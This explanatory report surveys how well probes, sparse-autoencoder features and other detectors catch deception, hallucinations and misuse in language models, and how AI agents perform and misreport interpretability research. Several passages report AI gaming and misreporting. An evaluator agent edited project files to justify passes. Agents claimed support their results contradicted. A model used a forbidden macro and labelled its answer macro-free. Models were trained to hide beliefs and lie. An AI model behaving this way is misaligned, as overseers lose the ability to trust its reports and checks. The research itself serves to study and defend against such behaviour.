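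Kantamneni and colleagues also found that one SAE feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's mainly by responding to punctuation, as the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Another feature's output repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from about a quarter of the labels. But they later found that they could have spotted both problems with an ordinary probe, by looking at the texts it responded to most strongly. The SAE's main advantage was convenience, since websites already offer labels for its features.

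Errors that would ruin a detector are also tolerable in exploration. A wrong suggestion wastes some of a researcher's time, and the researcher can confirm a right one by looking at the data. Marks is willing to treat SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely connected to a model's mechanisms, and thinks that people who hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts have more reason to change their minds. Marks thinks SAEs can also help remove an unwanted influence, such as gender, from a classifier when nobody has labelled examples of it. On the standard test of this idea, however, deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but still expects some harder problems to have no such easy alternative.

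Future SAEs could prove useful even if current ones aren't, as *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* acknowledges. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) suggest training SAEs on a single subject, such as medical text, so that they don't spend most of their features on common, generic patterns. All three researchers work at Parsed, a London company. Their approach would address the weakness that Korznikov's artificial data exposed, and an independent team could make it much more convincing by comparing such an SAE with an ordinary probe trained on the same medical text.

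These tests improved the reputation of ordinary linear probes, at least for detecting harmful requests; detecting deception is much harder. Some findings about very simple components have also held up well. The previous-token component that Trott tracked repeatedly appeared about 1,000 steps into training runs of 143,000 steps. In larger models, it appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger.

Induction heads have an even longer record of replication. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" comes up again later, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace". Researchers have found these components in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and at similar relative depths. Trott suggests that they generalise so well because their function is closely tied to predicting the next token, and because researchers defined them by what they do with tokens rather than by a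 human concept such as honesty. But induction heads became famous mainly for their proposed role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, and people still disagree about how large that role is.

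## How well do detectors that read a model's internals work outside their original tests?

Ordinary probes did well at catching harmful requests, where anyone can check a label by reading the request. Catching lies is harder, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else. The best-known deception probe still had excellent results in its first tests. Other researchers have since tried it on new models and new kinds of lies, so there is now much better evidence about when such a probe works.

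### How to train a deception probe

The probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Their recipe is surprisingly simple:

1. Collect short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal."
2. Present each statement twice as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one.
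3. Drop the last few words, leaving something like "The blue whale is the", so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true.
4. Save the activations for the remaining tokens from one layer, and train a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had received.
5. Score a new reply by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens.
6. Set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies score above it.

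During this training, the model processes the same words after both instructions and never lies, so the probe learns to recognise the effect of being told to deceive. The researchers hoped the same pattern would appear when a model deceived someone in a realistic situation.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B in situations unrelated to its training examples, such as hiding insider trading from a manager or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still judged this insufficient for a robust defence against deception. The probe sometimes flagged honest replies, and a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change the share of deceptive replies it caught.

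For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent mismatch between the original paper and its code. The original paper describes setting the threshold so that 1% of replies score above it, but the code set it so that 1% of individual tokens did.

This gives long replies more weight than short ones. Suppose that 98 of 100 ordinary replies have 100 tokens each, none scoring above 0.2, and the other two have ten tokens each, all scoring 0.9. A threshold of 0.2 then flags 20 of 9,820 tokens, far fewer than 1%, but 2% of replies. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calibration, the share of lies caught on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have been too low and must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. The correction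 doesn't affect the AUROC figures.

### Features labelled "deception"

Instead of training a detector, a company could look for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that already have "deception" in their labels. Four independent researchers, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), tested this approach in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, giving each model an invented transcript in which it was secretly the leader of the Fascist team and the other players demanded to know which side it was on. An honest answer would probably lose the game, and all 38 models lied at least once.

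The team then looked at labelled features from a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Features for "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, the one for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

They also tried to stop the lying with Goodfire's dashboard for Llama 3.3 70B, which lets users turn features up or down. In this version of the game, the teams were snails and slugs, and Llama was the secret Slugmaster. It kept claiming to be a snail, even with features such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" turned all the way down. Across all their experiments, they tried more than 100 deception-related features without success. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop Llama from mentioning bananas, so the dashboard worked for at least some topics.

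DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they ran some models only twice. Lying is also part of the game, so a model might treat its answer as fiction, like Gemini playing the secret agent. But a customer who bought a deception control would reasonably expect it to have some effect in this game.

Analysing features without relying on their labels worked better in the team's second experiment, which offered Llama models chances to trade on inside information. Average feature activations separated replies that made the trade from replies that refused. This is limited evidence that features can detect dishonesty, because anyone could tell a trade from a refusal by reading the reply. The features that differed most had labels such as "Trade execution code patterns", which suggests that they detected trading rather than dishonesty.

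Individual neurons, which Cammarata's essay recommends studying directly, have also had mixed results as detectors. In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without using labelled examples (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

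### One probe for every kind of lie?

Apollo's probe learned from a single pair of instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined whether one pair is enough. The researchers, from the training programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, used Apollo's instructions to build a probe for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies. The average AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 in a game where the model had to convince someone of a lie, but fell to 0.374 when the model was under pressure to deny a fact it knew. There, the probe did worse than guessing because honest replies usually scored higher than lies.

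Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than the Llama model that Apollo used, so some of the drop may come from the change of model. But when the researchers trained and tested a probe on the same collection, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the necessary information and the default probe had learned a pattern that didn't generalize.

The team trained 2,000 probes to find out what most affected performance. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the differences, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. The team therefore wrote separate pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure.

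Picking the best of these probes for each collection raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but the researchers picked them after seeing the results, which a customer can't do. A single probe chosen on separate examples scored 0.721, barely better than the default. To see whether a probe could be matched to a kind of deception in advance, Natarajan and colleagues generated new tests for each kind. The matching probe beat the default on 12 of the 16 but ranked among the top three on only eight. Matching therefore seems worth trying if a company knows what kind of lie it is worried about, but assuming that the right probe is obvious would be risky.

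The default probe wrongly flagged a lot of harmless fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful answer Gemma gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson, with instructions to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive had asked whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly. The researchers suggest that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

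### When two labels are the same

Such a mix-up is hard to spot during training because the truth and the answer the situation calls for are often the same. To study this, Jayabahu (2026) at the University of Waterloo built a small game, described in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives a model the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. The model should report the true value if an ally asks and the opposite value if a rival asks.

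| Who asks | True value | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a "truth probe" only on conversations with allies. The true value and the called-for answer always match in those conversations, so the researcher can't tell from the training data which one the probe has learned to detect. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that detects the called-for answer will rank those conversations backwards. If its AUROC there is a for the true value, it is 1 − a for the called-for answer.

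Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play this game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

Jayabahu points out that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe may just be detecting a copy of that value. The experiment shows that a very low score doesn't prove the truth is missing from the model's internals, but it doesn't provide a working lie detector. Jayabahu also doesn't claim that the same problem caused Natarajan's 0.374.

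In another experiment, two probes for Llama 3.1 8B both scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations. On the same set of rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The probes differed only in the system prompt used in their training data. A seller that validated its probe only on honest conversations couldn't tell which of the two it had.

Apollo's recipe has a related ambiguity. It labels examples by whether the instruction was deceptive, but a customer wants to know whether the model lied. If half the examples use each instruction, and the model lies at a rate p after the honest instruction and q after the deceptive one, the two labels agree on a share of examples equal to

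½[(1 − p) + q].

A perfectly obedient model lies whenever it is told to and never otherwise, so the labels "lied" and "was told to lie" always agree, and nobody can tell them apart. Suppose instead that half the examples tell the model to lie, and it lies in 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The labels then agree on 85% of all examples, and only the other 15% can help separate lying from having been told to lie.

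### Models trained to lie

A company worried about deception is probably more concerned that training has given a model something to hide than that the model will follow an instruction to lie. Cooney and colleagues compared detectors in both situations.

They first told 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They tested four detectors: Apollo's probe, a new probe of their own, a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's written reasoning and reply. All four generally did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging because researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. That result had raised the possibility that more capable models were harder to read.

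Next, the team trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One was trained to believe that its user was a woman. When the user asked it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine "contente", and its reasoning explained why. When the user asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief, and they tested whether the belief carried over to unfamiliar tasks in some of the models. They added these checks because they had found little evidence that earlier models trained to lie believed the opposite of what they said.

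Three of the detectors did much worse on these models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Cooney's new probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
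| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.82, but the test favoured it, since the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning gave the lie away.

Apollo's probe still had an AUROC well above chance. But its threshold had been set on ordinary chat and was wrong for this data, so its yes-or-no classifications were almost useless. A customer who had seen only the AUROC would not have known this.

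To find out why the probes failed, the team also gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction, without any special training. Apollo's probe still did no better than guessing, so this kind of lie was enough to defeat it. The new probe reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" This probe scored 0.85 when the secret was an instruction, so the training itself probably caused its later decline.

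Bad labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. In one test, models choose wrong answers to dangerous questions, supposedly lying to avoid causing harm. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers, and it disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the examples marked as lies. Some of those examples may be correct answers that were counted as lies.

These failures may be due more to the training data than to a general weakness of probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes at the research group FAR.AI on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. Most of the false statements contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the same transcript, which made the labels much easier to check. With this larger and more varied training set, probes became competitive with language models that read the text, and they worked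 well in the setting where Cooney's had failed. The researchers also used more complex probes, so the data doesn't account for all of the improvement, but performance improved as they added more data. FAR.AI ran these tests itself, but it has released the data, so others can check the result.

### Hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector has what looks like an easier job. It only has to predict whether an answer is wrong, whatever the model believes.

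The best-known method, semantic entropy, doesn't need a probe. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford described it in *Nature* in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The detector asks a model the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how spread out the groups are. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

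H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If all ten answers to a question name the same year, the entropy, H, is 0. If five name one year, three name another and two name a third, H is about 1.03, which suggests that the model is making something up. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method's average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning. The researchers intended the method to catch only arbitrary errors. If a model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time, H will be 0.

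Generating ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Jannik Kossen and colleagues, also at Oxford, trained probes to predict the entropy from the activations for a single answer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), they report that these worked better on unfamiliar data than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. The direct approach seems to transfer poorly. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that probes could detect errors within a dataset but generally failed to carry over to others. They concluded that models have no universal signal for truth.

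Many of the published scores in this field were also too high because of how researchers had marked the answers. A popular metric, ROUGE, counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Neil Armstrong" and a model replies, "The first person to walk on the Moon was Neil Armstrong, on 20 July 1969." Both words of the reference appear, but they make up only 2 of the reply's 15 words. The usual combined score is

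2 × (2/15 × 1) / (2/15 + 1) ≈ 0.24.

Researchers have often used a cut-off of 0.3, under which this correct answer counts as a hallucination. "Neil Armstrong" alone would score 1. A detector that only flagged long answers would therefore appear to detect hallucinations.

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Denis Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE with human judgments and found that it caught most wrong answers but also marked many good ones as wrong. When they replaced it with a language model whose judgments were closer to people's, the scores of several established detectors fell by up to 45.9%. Simple rules based on answer length could do about as well as complex methods. A company that quoted the old scores would be describing how well its product matched ROUGE's labels, rather than how well it detected wrong answers.

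Better labels can also lead to better detectors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Oscar Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to check the names, dates and citations in long answers, and trained probes on the results. On Llama 3.3 70B, their probes had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, although their training labels covered only things like names and dates. These are the researchers' own tests, but the maths result suggests that the probes learned something broader than their training examples.

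### Rakuten's detector for personal data

Very few companies have published evidence about detectors they have used in practice. One of the most detailed accounts is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, from 2025. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire couldn't train its detectors on customers' private messages, so it used artificial ones written by a language model. The two companies tested the detectors on real messages in English and Japanese. This is a proper and difficult out-of-distribution test because Goodfire had no access to the real data when it designed the training set.

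The detector reads the internals of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that processes the same messages alongside the main model that answers Rakuten's customers. Rakuten therefore has to pay to run a second model. This is fairly cheap, but a probe on the main model would have cost almost nothing extra.

On the real messages, probes that used SAE features found more of the personal data than probes that used the raw activations. This surprised Goodfire, since SAE probes had mostly done worse in such comparisons elsewhere. Possible reasons it gives include the large gap between the artificial and real messages and the amount of Japanese text. In a separate comparison on artificial data, the SAE probes had no advantage on English text alone. The result is therefore good evidence for using SAE probes on this task, but not for expecting them to do better in general.

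In Goodfire's most striking comparison, the SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when prompted to find the personal data. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of personal data found. The result shows that the activations contained information that the prompt failed to bring out, but prompting a small model is a weak baseline. Larger models did about as well as the probe, though GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much.

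The strongest alternative to the SAE probe was DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that the team fine-tuned for the same task. It matched the probe when a detector had to mark exactly the right words, and did better when marking half of them was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is better for some customers, but argues that a company already running one probe can add others at almost no extra cost, and that people can inspect SAE features to see whether a probe relies on something sensible. The first argument is convincing if a company needs many detectors. On the second, Goodfire says the features are very interpretable but doesn't report the results, so a buyer has much better evidence that the detector works than that anyone can understand it.

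### Probes at the large AI developers

Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests had a different gap between training and use. The researchers trained them on short prompts, but Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on long inputs by adding whole code repositories to harmful and harmless requests. The way a probe combined its token scores greatly affected its performance.

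| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| A probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| The probe Google selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens hides an attack among the harmless ones, but taking the highest score can cause false alarms, since a few of the many harmless tokens will probably score high by accident. The selected probe averages scores over ten-token stretches and uses the highest average. Google could also have trained probes on long prompts, but that would have cost about 22 times as much.

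A buyer who had seen only the results on short prompts would have thought these probes were roughly equal. Even the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several messages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about 14%. Google says the research informed the probes it deployed in Gemini, but its own researchers built the test sets behind all of these figures.

Reflection AI also tested a probe on its own model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%.

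In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that combines linear probes with language models that read the conversation. It blocked only 0.05% of production traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing power of a system in which a language model checks every exchange. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how well the probes would work alone. The system is designed to detect dangerous requests and answers, not lies.

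Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks and towards research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One priority is white-box monitoring, which would use the internals of Anthropic's own models to catch misaligned behaviour that they don't mention in their written reasoning. Such monitoring seems needed because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a detector like Cooney's GPT-5.5 Pro judge will have less to read.

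A greater need for white-box monitors doesn't show that they work. Lindsey lists improving, evaluating and deploying them as work for the team. Anthropic's change of priorities is a research plan, so it isn't evidence that a lie detector sold by another company works.

### What the successful detectors had in common

The detectors that transferred best mostly had labels that people could check without knowing what a model believed. People can recognise a phone number in a real message as easily as in an artificial one, and experts can usually agree on whether a request is for help with a cyberattack. Obeso's team could check a date by looking it up. FAR.AI came closest to having checkable labels for lies, by training mainly on statements that contradicted something already known. Apollo's training labels were just as certain, but they recorded which instruction the model was given rather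 than whether it lied.

Reliable labels are not enough if the training examples all contain the same shortcut. Jayabahu's labels were perfect, but the probe still ranked the rival conversations backwards until the training data included some of that kind. Adding examples helps only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on them. Natarajan's team tried 12 sets of factual statements, which made almost no difference because the honest and deceptive examples still differed in the same way.

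A detector can also learn the right pattern but still fail because of the steps that turn its scores into an alert. Google fixed most of its problem with long prompts by changing how the probe combined token scores. Apollo's probe kept an AUROC of 0.75 on models trained to lie, so a better threshold would have recovered some of its performance. Choosing that threshold requires examples from the setting where the detector will run. Rakuten had real messages to test on, but nobody has a collection of confirmed lies from a commercial model that was trying to hide something.

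## How do AI-generated and misattributed claims get in?

The exaggerated claims so far mostly began with real experiments whose results people overstated. AI systems have made it easy to produce doubtful claims in other ways. AI agents now design interpretability experiments, run them and write up the results. Some papers contain references or data that a person or a model made up. Some websites publish AI-written accounts that attribute findings to studies that don't contain them. Readers can check an agent's result by rerunning its code, a reference by looking it up, and an account of a study by reading the study itself.

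### Interpretability research by AI agents

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects. An AI agent carried out 20 of them, ten testing a published finding and ten working on an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten, included for comparison, consisted of the public code and data behind papers by people.

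The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, is itself an AI agent, built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It reads the write-up, inspects and runs the code, then works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether someone else can reproduce the results, and whether they carry over to a new model or new data. For the rerun, a fresh session gets the plan and the code but not the final report, because an agent given the expected answer might just repeat it.

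On average, projects failed 27.3% of the consistency checks and 60% of the execution checks. A project failed a check if it failed in any one of three evaluation runs, which can inflate these rates. The execution checks also penalise repetitive code, and MechEvalAgent and the human experts agreed on that item less than half the time.

The consistency figure averages five checks with very different failure rates. About 80% of projects lacked error bars or significance tests, 23.3% departed from their plan, 23.3% didn't justify important choices, and 6.7% relied on tiny effects. If the average weights all five checks equally, about 3% of projects, or one in 30, failed the most serious check, which is whether the conclusions match the recorded results.

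In that project, the agent was testing a well-known account of how a language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". It picked out the components supposedly responsible and measured how much of the model's preference for "Mary" they reproduced on their own. They scored −4.2%, where 100% would be a full reproduction, so they slightly favoured the wrong name, but the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes remember published results from their training data. An agent that did so would confirm a famous finding whatever its own experiment showed.

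The reruns also showed that an agent studying how a model predicts acronyms such as "CEO" had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. The agent reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72. The shortcut lowered the score here, but it could just as easily raise the score in another case. In another project, an agent ran the right control but ignored the result. It claimed to have found an important circuit even though removing that circuit affected the model only 0.73 times as much as removing random components.

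People's projects did only slightly better overall, passing 78.9% of the checks compared with about 75% for the agent's. One human team published robustness results without the code that produced them, and another uploaded a notebook file that wouldn't open. The clearest difference was in the check for error bars or significance tests, which six of the ten human projects passed and none of the agent's 20 did.

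MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts found, plus 51 that they had missed. When the researchers stopped it from running code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%. This is good evidence for rerunning code instead of just reading papers, though only one expert reviewed each project and all three experts were co-authors of the study. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. The researchers had to restrict its access to the files, and it still tended to avoid giving bad marks. A company that uses an agent to check its safety tool should also restrict the agent's access to the files it is checking.

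### A system that finds its own hypotheses

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a more ambitious system that proposes hypotheses about AI models, runs experiments, checks the results and revises its ideas. They tested it on 16 recent interpretability papers. They gave Mechanist only the claim to test, without the paper or its code, and it had to design its own experiment.

Human experts then scored each attempt on its use of data, design, execution and analysis. Mechanist averaged between 83% and 92%, roughly 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code. The scores measure how well the system did the work, not the share of claims that replicated, so a careful attempt that contradicts a paper can score highly. Mechanist did worse on papers about safety, scoring 67.4%.

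In this test, a system that knows the desired conclusion can aim for it, a weakness that MechEvalAgent's reruns were designed to avoid. The scoring partly allows for this by checking for controls and fabricated results. The AI judges also found it much harder than the human experts did to tell the systems apart, probably because the experts noticed subtler mistakes.

One of Mechanist's discoveries shows why readers would still want to look at the code. In the experiment, a "teacher" model with unsafe laboratory habits answered safety questions, and a filter kept only the safe answers. A "student" model trained on those answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for a student with a normal teacher. If this is right, companies can't make training data safe just by removing unsafe text.

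The paper's main text gives Qwen3.5-9B as the starting point for both the teacher and student models, while the appendix gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the teacher. This matters because the standard version of the experiment starts both from the same model. The appendix also describes the student's training data in one place as 2,321 examples with prompts from a published benchmark, and in another as 2,380 examples with prompts written independently of that benchmark. These discrepancies may well be left over from editing, and the finding may be sound. Still, readers can't be sure from the paper which experiment produced the 48.6%, though they could find out by running the code.

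### Can models tell which research is worth doing?

If agents can produce studies faster than people can read them, models that pick out the promising ones would help. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

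The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it may have done no better than chance. The same was true of nearly all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

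Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

The human judgments are not very reliable either. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion, and much of the rise to 77% came from selecting clear cases. TASTE is therefore a reason not to let current models set research priorities, but it doesn't test whether they can spot a false result. MechEvalAgent could often do that once it was able to run the code.

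### Invented references and data nobody could check

Language models sometimes make up references with plausible authors and titles. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding 100 invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. They came from 51 of the 4,841 papers it scanned, or about 1%. GPTZero has a commercial interest in reporting a high number, but anyone can check whether a reference exists.

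A fake reference suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up, and it leaves the reader unable to trace the claim it supports, though it doesn't prove that the paper's experiments are wrong. Reviewers have less and less time for such checks. Bai and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS grew from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers to get better scores from AI reviewers.

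Publishers have responded mainly by making authors responsible. Since 2023, arXiv has barred authors from listing AI tools as co-authors, asked them to report significant use of text generators and held them responsible for mistakes these tools introduce. In October 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review elsewhere. NeurIPS let authors use any tool in 2025 but held them responsible for the content. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR, another large conference, required authors to disclose their use of language models and warned that it could reject papers that broke the rules. These rules may deter carelessness, but enforcing them doesn't involve rerunning experiments.

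Two well-known cases from 2025 show how far a doubtful paper can travel. Neither concerned an interpretability product.

Researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that AI models' accuracy collapsed on harder versions of certain puzzles. Alex Lawsen posted a reply on arXiv, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with "C. Opus", meaning Anthropic's Claude Opus, as first author. The reply was partly a joke, but many people shared it as a serious rebuttal, and some took it for Anthropic's official response.

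The reply correctly pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. But it also made a bad mistake about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of N discs between pegs. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. At about five tokens per move, a model needs roughly 5,000 tokens to write it out. The reply squared the number of moves, which gives over five million tokens and makes it look as if the models had simply run out of space. Lawsen later wrote about the joke and its errors, but such corrections rarely reach everyone who shared the original.

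The other case was a paper that a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted in late 2024. It reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after getting an AI tool. Leading economists praised it and major newspapers covered it. After a computer scientist raised doubts, MIT investigated, and in May 2025 it declared "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. MIT didn't publish the details of its investigation, citing student privacy, and there is no particular reason to think AI generated the data.

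Anyone could find the mistake in Lawsen's reply by working through it by hand, but the MIT paper relied on company data that readers couldn't see. A buyer has the same problem when a safety vendor reports excellent results on private customer data. The results may be real, but the buyer can't tell by reading the report more carefully.

Researchers have also invented a study on purpose. In the auditing game that Anthropic used to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the model had learned about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 supposed flaws in the systems that grade AI models' answers. The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's texts sometimes named the Oxford study. The NLA had correctly detected something the model had learned, but an auditor who didn't know the background could easily have concluded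 that the study was real.

### What a machine-written account added to Anthropic's paper

The articles on The Bleeding Edge, a newsletter and podcast site about AI, are "not hand-written", according to the site's *Content Pipelines* page (2026). Every Friday, a program collects material from 18 newsletters and has Claude turn it into a briefing and longer articles, which go online automatically. The safeguards described on that page deal with software crashes and formatting errors, so a wrong fact wouldn't trigger them.

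Two days after Anthropic published its NLA research, the site ran The Bleeding Edge's *Anthropic Read Claude's Mind to Fix a Production Bug* (2026). The table compares the article's main factual statements with the paper.

| The article | Anthropic's paper | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The bug was in the model "paying customers were running last week" | It appeared in "early training checkpoints" of Claude Opus 4.6 | A problem during training became a fault in a live product |
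| It degraded output "in certain non-English language paths" | The model answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic and other languages | The problem is almost reversed |
| An "unrelated attention pattern" had captured the model's language concepts | Some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | A made-up mechanism replaced the likely cause |
| "The fix shipped to production" | The researchers found training data that matched their suspicion | The fix and its release are additions |
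| A Claude variant did "suspiciously well" on an internal test | Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro in a training task and labelled its answer as macro-free | The high score is an addition, and the broken rule is missing |
| Anthropic fixed the model with "mechanistic interpretability" | The part of an NLA that writes the text is a "non-mechanistic method" | The article puts the method in the wrong category |

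These errors are substantial. The shipped fix, which the article calls "the entire story", has no basis in the paper. The wrong details are also very specific, which makes them more convincing. A reader who knows a little about language models might well accept an explanation involving attention patterns and output heads.

Some of the errors may have come from the other people's newsletters that the program works from, rather than from Claude. Anthropic's own publicity may also have contributed. Anthropic introduced the language problem as an example of using NLAs "to improve Claude's safety and reliability", which someone reading in a hurry could take to mean that NLAs fixed it. But in the same summary, Anthropic clearly refers to "an early version" of Opus 4.6 and credits NLAs with helping to find the training data responsible.

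The article correctly warns that an NLA produces a paraphrase and not a proof, that a model might learn to evade it, and that customers can't run one on a closed model. These caveats could reassure a reader because they make the author seem careful. But the article then says that none of them "undo the result", and the result it means is a fix that the paper doesn't report.

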